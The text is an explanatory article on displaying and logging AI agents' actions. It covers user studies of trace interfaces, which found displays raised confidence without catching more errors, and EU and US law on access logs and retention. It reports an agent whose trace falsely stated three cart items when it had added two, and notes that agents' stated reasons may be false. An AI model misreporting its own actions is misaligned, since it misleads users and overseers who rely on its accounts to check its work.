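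In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, the results were:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

The failed pizza order began with a false statement in the record. The participant had added two side dishes, and the trace reported three items in the cart, although the agent had added only two items. The participant read the trace and believed it.

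The recipe errors were harder to spot because they mostly came from something the agent hadn't done, usually scrolling down to a section whose heading was already visible. A list of actions has no entry for a missing scroll, so a person could read every line and still not notice the error.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One found out because Magentic-UI asked, and the other happened to be watching.

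Participants called the traces wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result and opened the details only if something seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants also wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, which is when a trace is hardest to follow. One said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened.

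### Three summaries compared

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The Citation display gave a short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots. The Specification listed what a correct answer required, marked which requirements the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. Participants could still open the full trace.

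Each display had its own three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. Participants judged whether each answer was correct.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since no task appeared with more than one display. The times also include participants thinking aloud. But the participants' comments help explain why the Flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The Flowchart showed a sensible plan clearly but left out the small mistakes the agent made in carrying it out.

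A flowchart of the expense request would have the same effect. "Find receipts, search for missing ones, add up the total" is a good plan, and a user who saw only those steps would have no reason to ask about a clinic.

The Specification avoided some of this by showing what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find. But several people felt lost without a narrative of the run, and one said the context was "very torn apart". Participants went back to the original trace eight times when using the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation display.

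Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to rank the displays, and the full trace came last on average for general preference. Eight people also ranked the displays for checking an answer, and the full trace came first in that ranking. People seem to know that the details help but still not want to read them.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

The third study combined the most useful parts of these designs. The new interface kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshot. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unclear, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

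The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and old displays, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a correction for small samples. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 1.34 and the correction about 0.96, so *g* is 0.96 × 1.18 / 1.34, or about 0.85. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

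| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy is even less impressive because participants apparently caught no more errors with the new display. Participants made 48 judgements with each display, 24 of them about wrong answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 errors with each display. The overall score rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements only because participants wrongly rejected two good answers with the old display and none with the new one.

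The new display saved about 40 seconds when people found an error, but didn't help them find more errors. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so even this benefit is uncertain. Across all judgements, participants were only about 12 seconds faster.

The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, though its interval only just excludes zero. The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and could then miss an error elsewhere. One admitted relying on how sensible the plan, requirements and assumptions seemed.

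The test may understate the difference between the displays, because participants could use a web browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Both a better display and a false sense of confidence might matter more for people who check less.

### Why AgentTrace did better

Peng and Li asked what an agent had done to a computer. If the agent opened a network port, a complete trace records it, and a good display only has to help the user find the entry. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether an answer was right. That can depend on an assumption the agent never questioned or a web page it never visited, and rearranging the trace won't show the user what was on that page.

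The user with the expense claim could ask either kind of question. The 41 files are enough to answer "Did it open anything medical?", provided that someone recognises the letter. But "Is the total right?" depends partly on receipts that the assistant may never have found. A taxi receipt that doesn't contain the word "reimbursement" won't appear in the search results, and no display of those results will show that it is missing. A list of assumptions could help by showing that the assistant had looked outside the travel folder only for files containing that word.

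The comparisons also used different baselines. AgentTrace was compared with a summary and a simplified log, which are easier to improve on because they leave things out. The final Magentic-UI design was compared with a full trace and screenshots.

Peng and Li count greater confidence as a benefit, and their participants did become better at finding risks, but with AgentTrace they still missed an average of 1.2 of the five risky actions. We can't tell from the overall ratings whether participants also felt more confident about the actions they missed, as people did in the Magentic-UI test. Peng and Li also measured "calibrated trust" by asking people to rate statements, but people can't reliably report whether their own trust is justified.

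Neither experiment scored whether people could tell why an agent had opened a particular file. Participants in both projects wanted to know why agents took the steps they did, but the only evidence on a display built to explain this is that some people found AgentTrace's provenance view hard to follow. A clear display could even worsen people's understanding if it presented the agent's stated reason as fact, since that reason may be false.

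### Matching the display to the question

No single level of detail suits everyone who reviews an agent's run. The evidence supports using different displays for different questions, though some of it is limited.

| Question | Suitable display | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it looking in the right place? | Search words and the first file names, while it works | Accounts from Claude Code users |
| What did it touch or change? | A timeline, a grouped list of files and a separate list of lasting changes | Clear gains in the small AgentTrace test |
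| Is the answer right? | Requirements, assumptions and sources, linked to the full trace | Possibly faster checking, with no more errors found |
| Why did it open this file? | The path back from that one file | No direct test, and some trouble with AgentTrace's version |

For the expense request, a display could start with a few lines and let the user open each one. Suppose the search turned up four useful receipts, so that six files contributed to the total:

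```
October travel expenses

Read 41 files
   3  in the "Travel" folder
  38  found by searching the whole drive
      for "reimbursement"

Used in the total:       6 files   [show]
Not used in the total:  35 files   [show]

Also checked: your calendar, October 14   [why?]
```

This is hardly longer than "Read 41 files", but it includes the search word and shows that the assistant looked through the whole drive. It also separates the files that contributed to the answer from those that didn't, which a user worried about privacy should check first. The "why?" button beside the calendar would lead to the letter, then to the search, and then to the expense policy. The user would have to follow only that path and could ignore the other 40 files.

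A program could fill in most of these lines by counting and grouping entries in the record. It would need good provenance links to separate the used files from the unused ones, and where those links were uncertain, a model might have to guess. The display should label those guesses so that users don't mistake them for verified facts.

Several research tools condense agents' work to make it easier to read. Peng and Li describe WaitGPT, which shows a model's data-analysis code as a step-by-step picture while the code runs. AgentLens summarises an agent's events in a hierarchy and traces their causes, and DiLLS summarises the work of several agents at three levels of detail. These tools mainly serve analysts, developers and other experts, who have more reason than an ordinary user to learn a complicated display.

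If a language model writes the summary, it also selects what to include. A summary of how the assistant calculated the October total could reasonably omit "Letter 12 June", because the letter contributed nothing to the total. But a user who wanted to know what the assistant had read would most need to see that letter listed, so a written summary should appear above a complete list of files, not replace it.

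## Who is entitled to the record, and what does it expose?

The full list of 41 files would interest more people than the user who asked for the total. An employer that runs the assistant may need the list to check that its rules were followed. The people named in the files also have an interest, and they may not know the assistant exists.

The expense example doesn't show this last group separately, because the user is also the clinic's patient. Suppose the clinic has its own agent that looks for overpaid bills, and that agent opened this patient's file in June, before the clinic sent the letter. The patient gave that agent no instructions and can't see its records. The patient has to ask the clinic about the access, and the answer may depend on what the law requires the clinic to disclose.

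### A bank customer who asked who had looked

The main European precedent is *Pankki S* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) about human staff at a Finnish bank. J.M. worked for the bank and was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had opened his customer data several times in the last two months of 2013. On May 29, 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank, which had by then dismissed him, who had viewed the data, on which dates and for what purposes.

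The bank refused to name the employees, because their names were their own personal data, but it explained why they had opened J.M.'s data. J.M. had advised a customer, and someone with J.M.'s surname owed that customer money. The bank's internal auditors wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest, and concluded that there was no conflict. Every employee who had opened the data had also given the auditors a statement of their reasons. After Finland's data-protection authority rejected J.M.'s complaint, J.M. went to a Finnish court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

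The CJEU held that consulting someone's data counts as processing it, so the person has a right to know the dates and purposes of the consultation. The date matters because an access has to be lawful at the time it happens. The organisation may also have to provide a copy of the information in its log, since the log shows the "frequency and intensity" of the accesses. This helps the person judge whether the stated purpose is believable. For example, 40 accesses would cast doubt on the claim that a file was opened only to check whether two people with the same surname were the same person.

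J.M. had no general right to the employees' names. The GDPR entitles people to know who received their data, but employees who act on their employer's instructions don't count as recipients. A person can get their names only if the names are essential to exercising that person's rights, and only after someone has weighed the employees' rights too. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but didn't claim that his colleagues had acted on their own. The court pointed him to the data-protection authority, which can demand whatever it needs to check the explanation. Mondaq's commentary on the case suggests that names might be due if employees had looked without authority. It adds that EU countries may adopt rules for particular sectors, so in some places a patient may be entitled to more than a bank's customer.

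### What carries over to an agent

The GDPR's definition of processing includes automated operations, so the clinic's patient should be able to get the dates and purposes of the agent's accesses, much as J.M. could.

However, the purpose of an access does not explain what caused it. The clinic could reply that its agent was looking for overpaid bills, but that would be true of every file the agent opened and would not tell the patient why it opened this one. The heading of the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023), refers to a right to know "the reasons for the consultation", but the ruling itself refers to purposes. The bank could also ask its staff for their reasons, while the clinic would have to check its agent's explanation against the trace.

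The judgment might entitle the patient to more, because the court said that an organisation may have to supply extracts from documents or databases when people can't otherwise understand their data. The patient could argue that "file opened, 10:02" is unintelligible without the search that led to it, but this argument is untested for an agent's trace. The clinic could object that the agent's instructions are a trade secret. The GDPR's recitals protect trade secrets but don't allow an organisation to withhold everything on that ground.

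Software has no privacy of its own, so the court's reason for protecting employees' names doesn't cover the agent's identifier, though it could still cover the name of the clerk who started the agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), traces an agent's accesses to three origins: the system's design, its configuration (including scheduled jobs), and prompts from users. It says users' prompts could be the subject of a "duly justified" access request. A prompt such as "find everyone we overcharged in May" would explain far more to the patient than a general statement of purpose would.

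If an outside company's model processed the file, that company probably counts as a recipient. The patient might then learn which AI company received the data but not which clerk sent it.

### Agents at home

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. If the user runs the expense assistant on private papers, a friend named in one of them can't demand a log from the user.

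The company that supplies the assistant is not exempt, so the user can ask it for their own data. The friend could in principle ask too, but the company would have to find the friend's data in the user's files and answer without exposing the user. The friend would also have to suspect that an agent had read something, and the sister whose Signal message Muse read from a notification would have had no reason to suspect that.

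### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

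None of these articles requires a record of why the system did something. The most specific recording requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 86 comes closer by letting people ask a deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision, but opening a file is not usually such a decision.

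Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruiting staff and evaluating their performance. It doesn't include adding up travel expenses, and probably doesn't include a clinic's search for overpaid bills. But if an employer used another AI system to evaluate its staff's performance from the expense assistant's logs, that system could be high-risk even though the assistant wasn't.

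These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published the amending regulation on July 24 and that it took effect three days later. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of the negotiations, lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the uses covered by the first date. So for about another year, these articles won't oblige anyone to keep a log. Systems put on the market before the new dates generally have a grace period until their design changes significantly.

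The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. Someone who uses a consumer agent at home therefore has no duty to keep logs, and Article 19 requires the agent's provider to keep them only if the agent is a high-risk system.

### Health records in the United States

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, already requires logs, whether a person or an agent opens the file. Under the "audit controls" standard in its Security Rule, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle electronic health information for them must have ways to "record and examine activity" in the systems that contain it. The standard doesn't list the fields a log must have, and it doesn't require a log to record why a file was opened.

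It also doesn't give the patient a right to the log. Under a separate rule, patients can request a list of certain disclosures of their information to people outside the provider, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the provider's own operations. Access by the provider's own staff doesn't count as a disclosure. A US patient generally couldn't use these rules to get what J.M. got from his bank.

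HIPAA's duties fall on particular organisations and don't transfer with a document. Once the clinic's letter is on the user's private drive, HIPAA doesn't require an ordinary consumer assistant's access to it to be logged.

Even where the standard applies, if the clinic's agent signs in as a clerk, the log will show the clerk as the reader instead of the agent. NIST lists sharing health information as one case where proof of who acted is essential.

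Most of NIST's guidance on agents has been about identity, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST has also proposed security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. These are guidelines, so they don't give a patient or user a right to see anything.

### Spain's regulator asks for more logging and less

Several data-protection authorities have published guidance or reports on agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists publications from the EU's data-protection supervisor (November 2025) and the authorities of Britain (January 2026), Spain (February 2026) and Turkey (March 2026). A law firm's article on Mondaq about the Turkish guidance includes logging, monitoring and access controls among the points companies should assess.

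The AEPD discusses both the benefits and the risks of logs in detail. It recommends recording the information an agent handled in its reasoning, the sources it accessed and the services it used, so that data can be traced. It also suggests recording the inputs, the data passed between steps and the settings that control randomness, so that decisions can be repeated. An organisation that did all this would have most of what it needs to work out why its agent opened a file.

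The same guide warns that logs about users can become "hyper-surveillance", particularly when a component serves many tasks. If a company uses one language model for expenses, recruitment and customer complaints, the model's log will collect prompts and inferences from all three, including information about people who had nothing to do with the task. The guide therefore advises a "no log" policy for such components. The model's own log would show only where a request came from and its type, and the company would keep the content in a separate log for each purpose.

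This arrangement is sensible and preserves the evidence. Someone investigating the expense request could still read the prompt and the policy in the expense log, while the recruitment team could not. However, an investigator following a task that crossed from one purpose to another would need access to both logs.

### What the expense record gives away

The details that explain an access are often the most revealing ones. The table goes through a record of the expense request.

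| Part of the record | What it helps explain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account and file name | Which file the assistant opened, and when | Little, because the name is "Letter 12 June" |
| Search word | How the assistant found the letter | That the user may be claiming money back |
| Text in the context | Where the search word came from, and why the assistant checked the calendar | The contents of the files, including the letter |
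| Stated reason | What the assistant gave as its reason | Private details that it repeats |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the assistant gave its reason for opening the calendar as "Check whether the October 14 trip was for the clinic appointment", the employer would learn about the appointment from that line alone, even if every file's contents had been removed from the log.

Prompts can be just as revealing. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares visiting airline websites with asking an agent for a flight. The request might mention a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview that the traveller is keeping from their employer. A record of it shows what the person wanted, what constrained them and what they were willing to delegate. Like Luitel, Flanagan worries about identifiers that let companies link one person's activity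 across services.

Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should determine the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. The same questions apply to the log, because it puts the train ticket, the letter and the calendar entry together, though the user kept them in three places.

Employers have legitimate uses for these records, such as investigating a leak. But the same trace shows how a person phrases requests, how often they correct the agent and what they do between tasks. A manager could use it to rank staff who thought they were only getting help with expenses. European law's purpose limitation principle restricts such reuse, and once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Neither rule stops an administrator with access to a trace from reading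 it out of curiosity.

If a log stores the full text of files, anyone who can open it can also read them without access to the originals, even after the user deletes those originals. Coding agents sometimes read passwords, and a complete log would store those too, so an attacker might find it easier to steal the log than to search the whole computer.

### Keeping less, and what it costs

In *Trust by design*, Wee (2026) argues that organisations need "privacy-friendly records" of what agents do and why. The actions are easier to record than the reasons, because organisations can log actions without storing much text.

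A company can keep only metadata, such as times, tools and file names, and leave out the text. Claude Code's OpenTelemetry logs worked roughly this way in 2025. They recorded the length of a user's prompt but not its words, unless the company chose to include them. For the expense request, such a log could show that the assistant read the policy, searched the drive and then opened the letter. It wouldn't show that the policy contained the word "reimbursement". An investigator could guess that this word led the assistant to the letter, but couldn't rule out that the cause was a stranger's invoice the assistant had read just before.

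Replacing the search word with a hash may not keep it private. An ordinary laptop can hash a list of 200,000 common words in about a second, so anyone with the log could probably recover "reimbursement" by trying them all. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but then the investigator needs the key as well. Long documents are much harder to guess from their hashes, provided nobody else has a copy.

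**Local storage.** Claude Code also saves its sessions on the user's own computer. The user can then look up what happened without asking an administrator, though the model's reasoning isn't readable in the file. The company also doesn't need to gather everyone's traces in one place. But a user who wanted to hide something could edit or delete the file, and if the laptop breaks, the explanation may be lost. Local storage also doesn't help the person whose data the agent read, because the clinic can't answer a patient's request from a record that exists only on a former clerk's laptop.

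**Short retention.** Deleting a log limits how much anyone can steal or misuse later. In 2025, Claude Code deleted its local sessions after 30 days by default. A user who questioned the October expenses in November might still find the trace, but someone who found a problem at the end of the tax year would not. Microsoft keeps records of some AI applications for 180 days, which would have been far too short for J.M., who asked about accesses more than four years after they happened. It is also slightly shorter than the AI Act's six months (always at least 181 days).

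European law doesn't set a single retention period for access logs. In 2009, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU considered a Dutch city that kept residents' data for a long time but deleted its records of who had received that data after a year. The court held that this was not a fair balance unless keeping the records longer would be an excessive burden. An organisation that deletes an agent's logs within weeks but keeps patient files for decades could face a similar objection. Courts can also require an organisation to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied for about four months.

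Tamper-evident logs make deletion harder. If the text of the letter is part of a hash chain, removing it breaks the chain. A developer can avoid this by putting only the letter's hash in the chain and storing the text separately. An auditor can then verify the order of events even after the text is deleted.

Microsoft keeps the text of Copilot prompts out of the audit log, so an administrator needs a different tool to read it. A company can give the two permissions to different people, so the person who reviews thousands of log entries doesn't have to see what everyone typed. Restricting the text this way makes it easier to explain why the agent opened a file than deleting the text would, as long as someone with both permissions investigates. But the review takes longer, and it can leave out the user, who may be best able to explain an odd search word but have no access to the audit log.

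Restricting who can read the full record also fits the dispute in *Pankki S*. J.M. couldn't see the employees' names, but the authority could demand them and check the bank's explanation. Similarly, a patient could receive the dates and purposes of an agent's access, while an authority checks those purposes against the full trace. This works only if the clinic still has the trace when the complaint arrives.

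The most useful compromise is probably to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. For the expense request, the assistant's developer could delete the text of irrelevant files after a few weeks but keep the search word, the file names and the links between steps for a year. The user could still trace the letter to the search, and the search to a model call that had the expense policy in its context. However, they might not be able to check the policy's wording.
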